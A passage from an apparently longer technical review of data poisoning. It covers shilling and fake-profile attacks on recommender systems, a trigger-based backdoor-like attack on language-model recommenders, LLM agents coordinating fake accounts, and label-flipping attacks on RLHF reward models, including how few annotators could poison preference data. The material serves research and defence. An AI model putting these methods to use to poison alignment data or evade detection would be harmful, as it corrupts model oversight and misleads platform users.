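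Researchers also tried profiles that require far more knowledge. O'Mahony's group copied the complete profiles of genuine users and added a high rating for the target. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, proposed what they later called the favourite-item attack, which builds profiles from the items one particular user likes and so needs new profiles for each user. Neither attack is practical, but both help to show how well a perfectly informed attacker could do. The probe attack, which Sundar, Li and colleagues (2020) describe in *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits*, is a more realistic way to gain knowledge. The attacker gives a few items honest ratings, then builds the rest of the profile from the recommender's own suggestions and predicted ratings. Another type, the love/hate profile, is used mainly for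 demotion.

The sources disagree about how many items a random profile should rate. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues (2006) write in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that such a profile usually has to rate every item in the database to work. Sundar and colleagues found that longer profiles could be less effective. Their target was a film with 31 ratings averaging 1.9 stars, which was in nobody's top 40 before the attack. The film reached more users as the attack size grew from 1% to 7%, but at a fixed attack size of 3%, adding filler ratings could reduce its reach.

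The disagreement may come from how recommenders treat small overlaps. By the 1/√n rule, chance correlations are typically about 0.45 over five shared films, 0.14 over fifty and 0.04 over five hundred, so short fake profiles are more likely to correlate strongly with real users by chance. But many recommenders discount correlations based on few films. Lam and Riedl's recommender multiplied the correlation by n/50 when users shared fewer than fifty films. This cuts the 0.45 to less than 0.05, so an overlap of fifty gives the highest typical correlation of the three. O'Mahony's group had already found that short profiles failed against this discount. Because of the discount, Lam and Riedl had each fake user rate the whole catalogue.

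### The MovieLens experiments of 2004

Lam and Riedl tested random and average profiles against a user-based and an item-based recommender, using 25, 50 or 100 fake users to promote 22 films at once. The last column below shows the average number of these films in a user's top 40, calculated from the paper's percentage changes. Before the attacks, this average was 0.57 for the user-based recommender and 0.24 for the item-based one.

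| Recommender | Profile | Fake users | Rise in predicted rating (stars) | Target films in top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 25 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| User-based | Random | 100 | 0.83 | 10.0 |
| User-based | Average | 25 | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| User-based | Average | 100 | 1.30 | 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 25 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Item-based | Random | 100 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Item-based | Average | 25 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
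| Item-based | Average | 100 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

Against the user-based recommender, 25 average profiles, equal to a third of one per cent of users, raised predictions for the target films by a full star. Increasing the number to 100 added only another quarter of a star. With 100 profiles, 48% of the predictions for these films were at the maximum of 5, compared with 0.1% for the item-based recommender.

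An internal reviewer suggested that the user-based method was weak only because it used 20 neighbours, which made it easy for fake users to displace good ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, though the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack.

A film's popularity, measured by its number of ratings, mattered much more. When Lam and Riedl tested 100 average profiles on user-based recommendations, popularity accounted for 87% of the variation in effect between films, and the least popular films were the easiest to promote. The spread of a film's ratings made no difference, although they had also expected films that divided opinion to be easier targets.

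Popularity matters because only people who have rated a film can serve as Alice's neighbours for it. If only seven genuine users have rated it, even a handful of fake profiles with modest correlations can outnumber them. For a film with 2,654 genuine raters, the fake profiles must compete with the twenty whose taste is closest to Alice's.

The averages in the table mostly describe obscure films, since 14 of the 22 target films had 116 ratings or fewer, including one with none. The averages would probably be lower for established hits. However, a seller is likely to care most about a new product, which starts without ratings. Lam and Riedl advised operators to get early ratings from people they trust, such as professional critics.

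### Why item-based recommenders resisted

An item-based recommender predicts Alice's rating of film i from her own ratings of similar films:

p(u, i) = Σ s(i, j) · r(u, j) / Σ s(i, j)

Here u is Alice, s(i, j) is the similarity of films i and j, and the sums run over the films most similar to i that she has rated. Both groups used 20 such films in their experiments. No other user's rating of the target appears in the formula. The prediction is a weighted average of Alice's own ratings, so it can't exceed the highest of them, however many fake users give the target 5 stars.

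An attacker can still change the similarities. Both groups used a measure called adjusted cosine, whose numerator is

Σ [ r(v, i) − m(v) ] · [ r(v, j) − m(v) ],

summed over the users v who have rated both films, with m(v) as the user's average rating. Two films are similar if the same people rate both above their own average, or both below it. As Williams and colleagues point out, fake profiles alter only a portion of the ratings that an item has received, and everyone else's remain in the sum.

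Even this limited influence mostly disappears when the profiles are random. The first bracket is always positive because the target gets a 5, but the second is as likely to be negative as positive because the filler ratings scatter around the profile's average. Over many profiles the products roughly cancel, so the target doesn't become similar to any particular item.

Average profiles usually rate well-liked films above the profile's average and poor films below it, so they make the target look similar to well-liked films in general. Most users have rated those films highly. This probably explains why average profiles raised item-based predictions by up to 0.47 stars, while random profiles raised them by at most 0.07.

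But even a gain of 0.47 stars did little to improve the films' place in the top 40, where the average profiles did no better than the random ones. A film that resembles every good film gets a good predicted rating for most people but an outstanding one for few. Mobasher and colleagues found the same in a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users and 1,682 films, where neither average nor bandwagon profiles got the target into more than 3% of recommendation lists, even when the lists had 50 places.

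### The segment attack

The adjusted cosine formula suggests that an attack would work better if it made the target similar to a few specific films. The attacker has to rate the target and those films far above the profile's average, which means keeping the average low, as segment profiles do. For example, a profile might give 5 stars to the target and three horror films, and 1 star to 46 other films. Its average is 1.32, so the target and the horror films each lie 3.68 above it. The profile adds 3.68² = 13.5 to the numerator of the similarity between the target and each horror film. A genuine user who rated both films one star above their own average would add 1.

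For the target and each filler film, the same profile adds 3.68 × (−0.32) = −1.2. The recommenders in these experiments ignored items with negative similarity, so this tends to remove the filler films from the calculation, and the prediction then depends on the horror films. People who have rated the horror films highly see the change, and they are the audience a studio with a new horror film would want to reach. They are also less likely to complain about the recommendation than someone who only watches musicals.

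To test this, Mobasher and colleagues identified users who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They promoted 50 different films, one at a time, with profiles that gave top ratings to three of the five. The target's hit ratio among these users rose well above its level among users in general. Its predicted rating also rose more than with average profiles, which need more knowledge. A second segment, based on Harrison Ford films, gave similar results.

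Williams and colleagues reported that an attack size of 1%, or about ten fake profiles, raised predicted ratings among the horror fans by 0.6 stars. For comparison, moving a film from the dataset's average of 3.6 to the top of the scale would take a rise of 1.4 stars. The same profiles raised the fans' predicted ratings even more in a user-based recommender. The item-based method was therefore still more resistant, but an attacker with ten accounts and a list of famous horror films could now influence it.

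Two features of the design favour the attacker. The experimenters used the filler size that produced the largest shift for each combination of profile and recommender. A real attacker would have to find that size by trial and error. More importantly, they defined the segment by the same films they put in the profiles. Every user in the test had already given those films 4 or 5 stars, so linking the target to them was almost bound to raise its predicted rating.

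Mobasher and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by loosening the definition of the segment. The effect was smaller but still strong among users who liked any two of the five films, and even smaller among those who liked at least one. The attack can therefore work even if the attacker is somewhat wrong about what the audience has rated.

### What still applies to later systems

These are laboratory results from small datasets. Seminario notes in a dissertation on such attacks that researchers had based their models of malicious users on statistical distributions because nobody had studied them "in the wild".

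The attack sizes are also hard to apply to a large service. One per cent of 943 users is about ten accounts, while one per cent of ten million is 100,000. But by the arithmetic above, the number of people who have rated the target seems to matter more than the total number of users. A new product with a dozen ratings may be nearly as exposed on a large service as on a small one, at least where the recommender still compares neighbours.

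The account of item-based methods has held up better than the rest. Yang and colleagues later studied fake visits, which tie a target to chosen items much as segment profiles do, but without ratings.

It applies less well to recommenders that summarise the ratings before making predictions. Williams and colleagues tested one that used probabilistic latent semantic analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden patterns in who likes what, to sort users into overlapping groups. It then compared Alice with whole groups instead of individuals. When the attack was small, the horror profiles affected this recommender less than they affected the item-based one. Beyond an attack size of 5%, extra profiles had almost no further effect on it, whereas the item-based predictions kept rising.

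Matrix factorisation has no list of neighbours for a fake user to join, but the attacker still needs a profile with a target item and some filler items. Sundar and colleagues write that such attacks are also possible against matrix factorisation, although researchers have tested them mainly on neighbour-based systems. Filler that correlates well with genuine users doesn't necessarily shift the target's factors most.

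## Optimised fake users against later recommenders

Random, average and segment profiles follow rules of thumb about which ratings make an account look genuine. In the 2010s researchers began to compute fake profiles instead. They modelled how a particular recommender turns ratings into scores, then searched for the fake ratings that would raise the target item's score most. The computer security researcher Neil Gong and different co-authors did this for graph-based recommenders in 2018, matrix factorisation in 2020 and deep neural networks in 2021.

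### From rules of thumb to an optimisation problem

In all three papers, the attacker adds a limited number of fake users and looks for the whole-number ratings that maximise the target item's hit ratio. Each fake user rates at most n items besides the target.

The obstacles are the ones that attackers on reward models face, since the hit ratio changes in steps and ratings are discrete. Fang and colleagues build the fake users one at a time, let ratings take fractional values during the search, and replace the hit ratio with a smooth loss. For each genuine user u who has not rated the target t, the loss is

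l(u) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(u, i) − s(u, t)] / b)),

where s is the recommender's score, b is a small constant, and the sum runs over the items i on u's current recommendation list. A term is close to 1 while item i scores well above the target and close to 0 once the target is well ahead. The loss therefore roughly counts the listed items that the target has yet to overtake. Overtaking one item by a huge margin earns almost nothing extra, so this loss avoids the weakness of the average-score surrogate for reward models. Its drawback is that users for whom the target is far behind hardly affect the search.

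The search gives every item a weight, and Fang and colleagues use the n items with the largest weights as filler. They then discard the weights and draw each filler rating at random around that item's average. These profiles differ from ordinary average profiles only in how the filler items are chosen, so comparing the two shows how much that choice contributes to the attack.

### Graph-based recommenders

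A graph-based recommender treats users and items as points and each rating as a link between a user and an item. Fang and colleagues name eBay and Huawei's app store as users of such systems. To rank items for Alice, the software simulates a walker who starts at Alice and follows links at random, favouring high ratings. At each step the walker jumps back to Alice with probability α. The shares of time p that the walker spends at each point satisfy

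p = (1 − α) · Q · p + α · e,

where Q contains the probabilities of moving between points, and e is 1 for Alice and 0 for everyone and everything else. Alice's recommendations are the items she has not rated where the walker spends the most time.

A fake user adds a route to the target. The walker reaches a film that both Alice and the fake user have rated, moves to the fake user, and may go on to the target. Good filler films are ones that walkers from many users visit, but a walker at a film with thousands of ratings rarely moves to any one fake user. The optimisation has to balance how often walkers visit a film against how likely they are to move from it to the fake user. Differentiating the equation for p gives another linear system, which the attacker can solve to find the effect of each fake rating.

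On MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users, an attack size of 1% means about nine fake users. Optimised fake users raised a randomly chosen film's hit ratio in top-ten lists from 0.22% to 0.69%, while random and average profiles raised it to 0.30%. Each user gets ten recommendations from 1,682 films, so the average hit ratio is 0.59%, and the optimised attack made a random film about as visible as an average one.

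The same attack size had far more effect on a sparser dataset of Amazon video ratings. There the computed profiles achieved a hit ratio of 6.25%, about 70 times the average item's, and average profiles achieved 3.97%.

### Matrix factorisation and influential users

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, attacked matrix factorisation. To obtain a gradient, they assume that a fake rating changes the item's factors but not those of genuine users. If a fake user with factors z gives an item the rating w, the item's factors y respond as

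dy/dw = (λI + Σ x xᵀ + z zᵀ)⁻¹ z,

where the sum runs over the factors x of the genuine users who rated the item, I is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty on large factors. A fake rating pulls the item towards the fake user's tastes, and every genuine rating of the item weakens the pull. With the 64 factors used in the experiments, the matrix to invert has 64 rows. The full Hessian for their Yelp dataset would have over two million.

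The attacker also optimises over only the 400 genuine users with the most influence on predictions for the target. An influence function estimates how far those predictions would move if the dataset lost one user's ratings. The paper defines a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so taking the 400 users with the highest values is optimal. It nevertheless describes choosing the group as NP-hard and proves that a greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible influence.

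With 0.5% fake users on Yelp, or about 58 accounts, optimising over influential genuine users raised a random target's hit ratio from 0.15% to 22.6%. Optimising over all genuine users raised it to 23.0%, and over 400 random ones to 16.5%. In the other nine combinations of dataset and attack size, the influential users gave a higher hit ratio than the full set by less than two percentage points. Selecting them therefore adds little to the attack's strength, but it lets the attacker leave most users out of the calculation.

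Fang and colleagues compared these attacks with two computed attacks from 2016, but not with random or average profiles. The 2016 attacks were designed to change all the missing ratings rather than the top-ten lists. At 0.5% on Yelp they reached 16.2% and 17.6%, and at 1% both came within about three points of the new attack's 44.2%.

### Deep recommenders

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) attacks neural matrix factorisation, which combines the usual products of factors with a neural network. Neural networks take too long to retrain after each change to a fake rating, so the method avoids calculating how training responds to the fake ratings.

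The attacker first trains a copy of the recommender on the genuine data plus one fake user, who has rated only the target. Training then continues with an extra loss term that favours putting the target on more recommendation lists, so that the copy approximates the recommender after a successful attack. The attacker picks as filler the items that this copy predicts the fake user would like. A trained recommender gives high predictions to items that people have rated, so these predictions suggest which ratings could have produced such a recommender. This heuristic is not guaranteed to work. To keep the profiles varied, the method makes an item less likely to be chosen again each time a fake user rates it.

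The table gives top-ten hit ratios for randomly chosen targets. The "fixed profile" column shows the best result from whichever of the random, average and bandwagon profiles the experimenters tested.

| Recommender | Dataset | Fake users | No attack | Fixed profile | Computed profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | MovieLens-100K | 1% | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| Graph-based | MovieLens-100K | 5% | 0.22% | 0.52% | 1.68% |
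| Graph-based | Amazon video | 1% | 0.19% | 3.97% | 6.25% |
| Graph-based | Amazon video | 5% | 0.19% | 27.75% | 29.66% |
| Deep | MovieLens-100K | 1% | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.46% |
| Deep | MovieLens-100K | 5% | 0.25% | 0.81% | 1.51% |
| Deep | Last.fm music | 5% | 0.24% | 2.16% | 2.43% |
| Deep | MovieLens-1M | 5% | 0.17% | 0.80% | 0.99% |

Computed profiles outperform fixed ones every time, but only slightly where the fixed profiles already work well. The advantage is greatest for obscure films. When Huang and colleagues promoted MovieLens-100K films with fewer than six ratings, 5% fake users put them on 2.06% of lists with computed profiles and 0.25% with random ones. On the larger MovieLens-1M, it took about 300 fake accounts to put a randomly chosen film on 1% of lists.

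In a federated recommender, each user's device keeps its own ratings, trains on them and sends the operator only changes to a shared model. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send any changes, including ones that no set of ratings would produce. The operator also never receives the ratings, so it can't screen for suspicious ones.

### When the attacker cannot see the recommender

In the results so far, the attacker knows the recommender's design. An outsider usually has to train a surrogate model, optimise fake users against it, and hope they also work on the real system, which researchers call the victim.

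In 2018, Fang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker guesses the wrong type of recommender. They computed fake users for a graph-based recommender and injected them into one based on matrix factorisation. The computed profiles did about as well as profiles with randomly chosen filler items. With 1% fake users on the Amazon video data, the hit ratio was 41.6% for computed profiles and 41.4% for random ones. On MovieLens-100K the figures were 1.24% and 1.25%. At 5%, the computed profiles were slightly ahead on MovieLens and slightly behind on Amazon.

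Huang and colleagues report better transfer. With 5% fake users on MovieLens-100K, their attack reached 1.50% on a recommender it was not computed for, almost the same as on the one it was computed for. But the two recommenders differed only in their number of network layers, so this was a much easier test.

In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make transfer more reliable. They started with RevAdv, an existing gradient-based attack, and computed fake users against a surrogate based on weighted matrix factorisation. On MovieLens-1M, the attack raised the top-ten hit ratio by 32% when the victim was of the same type as the surrogate, but by only 16% to 22% on three other recommenders. The researchers attribute the difference to the fake ratings overfitting to peculiarities of the surrogate.

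Their method adds a step between training the surrogate and improving the fake ratings. The attacker looks for a small change Δ to the surrogate's parameters θ that weakens the attack as much as possible, then improves the fake ratings against this altered surrogate. In symbols, the attacker solves

min over fake ratings [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + Δ) ],

where L is the attack's loss and ε limits the size of the change. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so the method takes a single step of length ε in the direction that increases L fastest. This needs only one more gradient calculation per round. The aim is to find fake ratings for which L is flat around θ, so that moderate differences between surrogate and victim matter less.

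Xie and colleagues promoted five items at once and counted a hit if any of them appeared in a user's top 20. With 1% fake users on MovieLens-1M, the extra step raised RevAdv's hit ratio from 3.33% to 4.34% on BPR, which learns to rank items a user has chosen above those the user has not. On LightGCN, a graph neural network, the hit ratio rose from 4.91% to 6.42%, also a relative gain of about 30%. The paper's larger figure of 48% for BPR compares the attack with no attack, where the hit ratio was 2.94%. On the surrogate's own type of recommender, the step added only about 5%.

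The gains were tiny on the largest dataset, which has 52,643 readers of Amazon books. On BPR, one of the five books appeared in the lists of about 61 readers without an attack, 66 with RevAdv and 74 with the extra step. The attacker needed 526 fake accounts to reach 13 more readers.

Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on the attack's loss for the victim, but the proof assumes that the victim's parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. This is unlikely even for two training runs of the same matrix factorisation, because rotating all the factors together leaves every prediction unchanged. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and the experiments contain an unexplained discrepancy. Without an attack, the hit ratio of SimGCL, another graph network, is 1.52% in one MovieLens-1M comparison and 2.42% in another, a difference larger than the method's gain on SimGCL. The other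 four recommenders have identical figures in both comparisons.

All these attackers train the surrogate on users' ratings or clicks, which they assume they can collect from public pages. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate without such data. Their attacker submits invented histories to the recommender, extends each one with items from the lists it returns, and trains the surrogate to reproduce those lists. They use the surrogate to insert items into existing users' histories, but it could in principle also help an attacker who creates fake accounts.

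### Generative recommenders

Some newer recommenders give each item a short code of several tokens. A language model reads the codes of the items in a user's history and generates the code of the next item. Because the order of the history matters, an attacker can try to promote the target only to people who have just chosen a particular product.

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) call that product the trigger and use popular items as triggers. They first injected histories of random items that ended with the target. These made up 1% of the training histories and hardly affected what the recommender suggested after the trigger. When they placed the trigger just before the target, the share of triggered histories with the target in the top ten rose by 43 percentage points for industrial products, 34 for office products and 10 for short videos. For one test history that ended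 with a digital caliper, the poisoned recommender ranked a metal clamp first, while the clean one did not rank it in the top 50.

This resembles a backdoor, except that genuine users supply the pattern by choosing a popular product, so the attacker does not need to alter their histories.

AlignPoison also chooses which items come before the trigger. It favours items that the recommender often suggests, because these are probably common in real histories. It also favours sequences after which the recommender already tends to suggest the trigger. The attacker estimates both tendencies from the lists that the recommender returns for ordinary queries. The table shows the rise in the target's top-ten hit ratio, in percentage points, on histories that end with the trigger.

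| Dataset | Random items, 0.5% | AlignPoison, 0.5% | Random items, 1% | AlignPoison, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

For industrial and office products, choosing the preceding items carefully helped more with 0.5% fake histories than with 1%. At 1% on office products, random items worked almost as well. For short videos, doubling the number of fake histories made no difference to AlignPoison and slightly weakened the version that used random items.

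These figures aren't comparable with the hit ratios for other recommenders, because they describe only people whose latest choice was the trigger. If 1% of users have just bought the trigger, a rise of 36.7 points among them is a rise of 0.37 points among all users. This may still be worthwhile for a seller, since someone who has just bought a caliper is more likely to buy a clamp than the average customer is. The language models were also small, with 1.5 billion parameters in the main tests. A repeat on short videos with another model of about a billion parameters gave a rise of 18.7 points for AlignPoison and 13.6 for random items.

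### Groups of accounts run by language-model agents

Most of the attacks above choose all the fake ratings before injecting any. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language-model agents to run the fake accounts in rounds. A coordinating agent assigns some accounts to promote the target and others to rate ordinary items, either as camouflage or to test how the system reacts, and leaves the rest idle. After each round, it checks how the target's rank has moved and whether the platform seems to be ignoring or discounting the ratings, then changes the roles or slows the attack.

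Every method used the same number of fake users to promote unpopular items. Against matrix factorisation on MovieLens-100K, the group reached a top-ten hit ratio of 4.0%. The next-best method, a language-model planner that chooses among ready-made profiles, reached 1.36%, and bandwagon profiles reached 0.62%. On Netflix ratings, the group reached 1.82% and the next-best method 0.63%.

Part of this lead may come from the feedback rather than the agents' planning. The coordinator can drop an approach that isn't working, whereas a bandwagon profile cannot change after a bad start. On a live service, useful feedback would come only as quickly as the operator updated the recommender, so a campaign of many rounds could take a long time, and the operator could find and close some of the accounts before it finished.

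### Why results range from under 1% to over 40%

Researchers often rerun older attacks for comparison, and an attack's measured effect can vary greatly from one test to another. When Fang, Gong and Liu tested PGA, one of the two computed attacks from 2016, in 2020 with 1% fake users on Yelp, it put a random target on 41.6% of lists. Xie and colleagues reran it with 1% fake users on MovieLens-1M. The share of users with any of the five targets in their top 20 rose from 2.94% to 2.98% on BPR, and from 6.14% to 6.72% on weighted matrix factorisation. These are not strict replications, because the datasets and recommenders differ and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's attack.

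Sparse data is one likely reason. The average item in the Amazon video dataset has 4.5 ratings, so at 1% the 51 fake users give the target eleven times as many ratings as a typical item. The average film in MovieLens-100K has 59 ratings, so the nine fake ratings added at 1% make much less difference.

The treatment of missing ratings probably matters even more. The matrix factorisation in the 2020 experiments minimises errors only on ratings that exist. Users who have ignored the target don't count against it, so a batch of 5-star ratings can raise its predicted rating for almost everyone. Weighted matrix factorisation treats each missing rating as weak evidence that the user isn't interested, so the thousands of genuine users who haven't rated the target lower its score. This would explain why 526 fake accounts achieved so little on the Amazon books, although the average book had only 33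 genuine readers in the data. It would also explain why random filler did as well as computed filler in the 2018 transfer test, if most of the effect came from the 5-star ratings for the target. For a service that learns from clicks, the low figures are therefore probably the better guide to how much an attack would achieve.

The amount of data the attacker can see seems to matter less than these differences. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio at 5% fell from 0.99% to 0.92%. The 2020 attack on matrix factorisation also worked with partial data, but the attacker saw the ratings most closely connected to the target, which are probably the most useful.

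The choice of target items can make an attack look stronger or weaker. Most items in a catalogue have few ratings, so a random choice usually picks an obscure one. Xie and colleagues tested popular and unpopular targets separately. Against weighted matrix factorisation, RevAdv raised the hit ratio of unpopular items from 0.26% to 0.49% and that of popular items from 8.71% to 11.07%. The relative gain was larger for unpopular items (88% against 27%), but popular items reached ten times as many additional users.

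Finally, the experimenters measure success after training the recommender from scratch on the poisoned data. A live service may update its recommender continually, give more weight to recent behaviour, or wait before trusting new accounts. A deep recommender's output also varies from one training run to the next. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the target recommender 30 times and averaged the results, but a real attacker has to accept whatever the operator's training produces. The experiments also don't measure how long a promotion lasts once genuine users have seen and rated the item.

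## Flipped comparisons in reward models

Flipping comparisons gives an attacker less freedom than opening fake accounts. In 2024, Wu and colleagues released experiments measuring how far flips alone can promote a target. Their experiments are still the main evidence on promotion in reward models, although the largest model they attacked, LLaMA-7B, dates from 2023.

### The 2024 promotion experiments

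As mentioned earlier, the target was the outcome that the clean reward model scored lowest, and the success rate is the share of outcomes it outscored after the attack. Wu and colleagues used four kinds of data:

- Chatbot answers from a public safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, in which people had judged which of two answers was less harmful.
- Movements of three simulated robots, called Reacher, Hopper and Walker. Each item is a recording of 30 random steps, and the recording with the higher simulator reward wins.
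- Play in three Atari games, where the reward model sees the screen images.
- Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. Each item is the text of a review, and the review with the higher star rating wins.

| Items | Comparisons | Labels flipped | Success rate | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 30,000 | 0.3% (90) | 100% | Distance (the only one tested) |
| Hopper | 1,250 | 5% (62) | Over 60% | Gradient |
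| Hopper | 1,250 | 10% (125) | About 90% | Gradient |
| Reacher and Walker | 1,250 | 10% (125) | Just over 50% | Gradient |
| Atari | Not stated | 5% | Nearly 50% | Little difference |
| Reviews, neural scorer | 4,500 | 1% (45) | 60–70% | Distance |
| Reviews, neural scorer | 4,500 | 5% (225) | 100% | Distance |
| Reviews, linear scorer | 4,500 | 10% (450) | 100% | Gradient |

The figures are averages over five runs, each with fresh data, except for the chatbot result, which comes from a single run because training was expensive. With one target per run, an average of 50% could mean that the target reached the middle of the ranking every time, or that it went to the top in half the runs and hardly moved in the others. Promoting five targets at once gave similar results for the robots, games and reviews.

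Only the chatbot data contain comparisons that people made. A simulator or star ratings determined the other labels, so those are more consistent than human ones. This may make the attack look harder than it would be in practice, because disagreement between annotators brings scores closer together. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, a target with 30 wins needed 21 flips to overtake its rival, while one with 10 wins would need 41. The review experiment also differs from a real recommender, because a model trained to predict which review has more stars mainly learns how positive the text is.

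### Why some datasets were easier to attack

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The 90 flips in the safety data would be 7% of a robot dataset and 2% of the reviews. The number of comparisons that bear on the target is probably what matters, and in a large dataset these can be a tiny share of the total.

Wu and colleagues attribute the result on chatbot answers to repetition. The dataset covers a limited set of prompts and responses, so many comparisons involve answers that are identical or nearly identical to the target, and flipping any of them helps. A formula in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows how much repetition could matter. For linear scores, if none of the fixed vectors by which flips shift the gradient is longer than B, and μ is the largest similarity between the directions of any two, then K flips can shift the gradient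 by at most

B · √(K + μK(K − 1)).

Flipping 90 comparisons can shift the gradient at most 9.5 times as far as one flip could if the vectors are all at right angles (μ = 0), and up to 90 times as far if they all point the same way (μ = 1). The paper uses the formula as a certificate of safety, because no set of K flips can produce an attacker's chosen parameters if they require a larger shift than the formula allows. But one pair of identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset makes μ equal to 1, so the certificate would rarely help with data as repetitive as these.

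It isn't clear how much of the repetition is exact. Wu and colleagues cite *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) as the source of the safety data. The smaller BeaverTails release has 30,144 harmlessness comparisons among 30,207 answers, so each answer appears in about two comparisons on average. The larger release has 361,903 comparisons among 99,734 distinct answers, so each appears in about seven. If the attacked dataset was similar, most of the 90 flips must have involved answers that only resembled the target.

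A successor dataset could test this explanation. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) generated extra answers for each prompt and kept those with low textual similarity. If repetition made the first dataset easy to attack, the same attack should need more flips on the successor.

The reviews allow a cleaner comparison, because Wu and colleagues trained both a linear and a neural scorer on the same data. The attack needed twice the budget to reach 100% against the linear scorer as against the neural one. This is probably because a linear model has to compromise between a false label and the honest labels that contradict it, while a more flexible model can fit them all. The neural scorer had fitted every label in the clean training data, and the linear scorer had fitted 92%. The linear scorer was only slightly less accurate on clean test data, at 91.5% against 92.3%.

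No single attack worked best in every test. The gradient method did best on the linear scorer and on the simulated robots, whose states take only a few numbers to describe. Against the neural scorer of reviews, the attacker had to compress the inputs before computing a gradient, and the distance method, which flips the comparisons closest to the target, worked much better. On the robots, the distance method was about as good as the gradient method at budgets of up to 5%. An operator who tested only one kind of attack could therefore easily underestimate the risk.

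The attacker didn't need exact knowledge of the model. On the robots, flips computed for a network with a middle layer of 16 units worked about as well against the real network, which had 32. This is a mild test, because the two networks differed only in width. In another test, run on the robots and Atari games but not the chatbot answers, Wu and colleagues let the attacker see and alter only part of the data. Success fell fairly slowly as that part shrank.

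Test accuracy fell only slightly in all these settings, especially at budgets of up to 5%. The review test set had 500 pairs, so an accuracy of 92% in a single run has a standard error of about 1.2 points. An operator who trained the model once could not tell a one-point drop from chance.

### Newer reward models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the promotion attack on a newer reward model. The closest experiments flip labels without a target. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu, who was not part of the 2024 group, trained two reward models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons after flipping up to half of the labels at random. One was based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma-2 (two billion).

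The study measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, while Gemma-2 required 33%. Accuracy was much less sensitive. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 points.

The Bradley–Terry model explains why accuracy holds up. If an answer wins a comparison with probability p and a share f of all labels flip at random, the data will show it winning with probability

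f + (1 − 2f) · p.

With 10% random flips, an answer that should win 70% of the time appears to win 66%. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Random flips affect the whole dataset, while a promotion attack flips only comparisons that change one target's score. An attacker can therefore need a third of the labels to degrade the whole ranking with random flips, but less than one per cent to promote a single target.

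The choice of which pairs to flip mattered even without a target. When *Aligning to Illusions* flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both reward models lost nearly all their signal, but they kept most of it when the 30% with the largest margins were flipped instead. The damaging flips were therefore the hardest to recognise, because the two answers in those pairs are about equally good.

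Two answers can differ in many features and still have similar scores. This is therefore consistent with the earlier point that, with linear scores, how a flip moves the model depends on the difference between the two answers' features. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases a defence on that point.

The evidence can't settle whether larger reward models are safer, because each study compared only two models, and these differ in much besides size. Gemma-2's better resistance suggests that larger models might be safer, but in the review experiment the more flexible scorer was easier to attack. Random flips and chosen flips may have different effects on large models.

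### How many annotators an attacker needs

Wu and colleagues argue that the attack is feasible because a few people label most preference data. They point out that 70 annotators produced the safety data, so four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of it, assuming everyone labeled the same amount.

Some widely used datasets depend on even fewer people. About 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced its InstructGPT models. PKU-SafeRLHF used just over 28 annotators, who worked with an AI system. By contrast, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

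| Dataset | Annotators | Average share each | People needed for 5% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Over 70 | 1.4% | 4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Over 28 | 3.6% | 2 |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | 2.5% | 2 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | About 20 for 80% of the data | 4% | 2 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | 0.016% | 320 |

The last two columns assume that annotators within each group label equal shares of the comparisons. Real shares are usually uneven, so an attacker who could recruit the busiest annotators would need fewer people.

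However, annotators who control 6% of the labels have less freedom than an attacker with a 6% budget, because they can't choose from the whole dataset. If the operator assigns comparisons at random, four annotators out of 70 would see about five of the 90 comparisons that the attack on the chatbot answers flipped. They would also see about 1,700 others, and flipping enough of those might work too, but nobody has tested this on the safety data. Annotators who don't care which harmful answer they promote have an easier task, because they can choose one after seeing their assigned comparisons.

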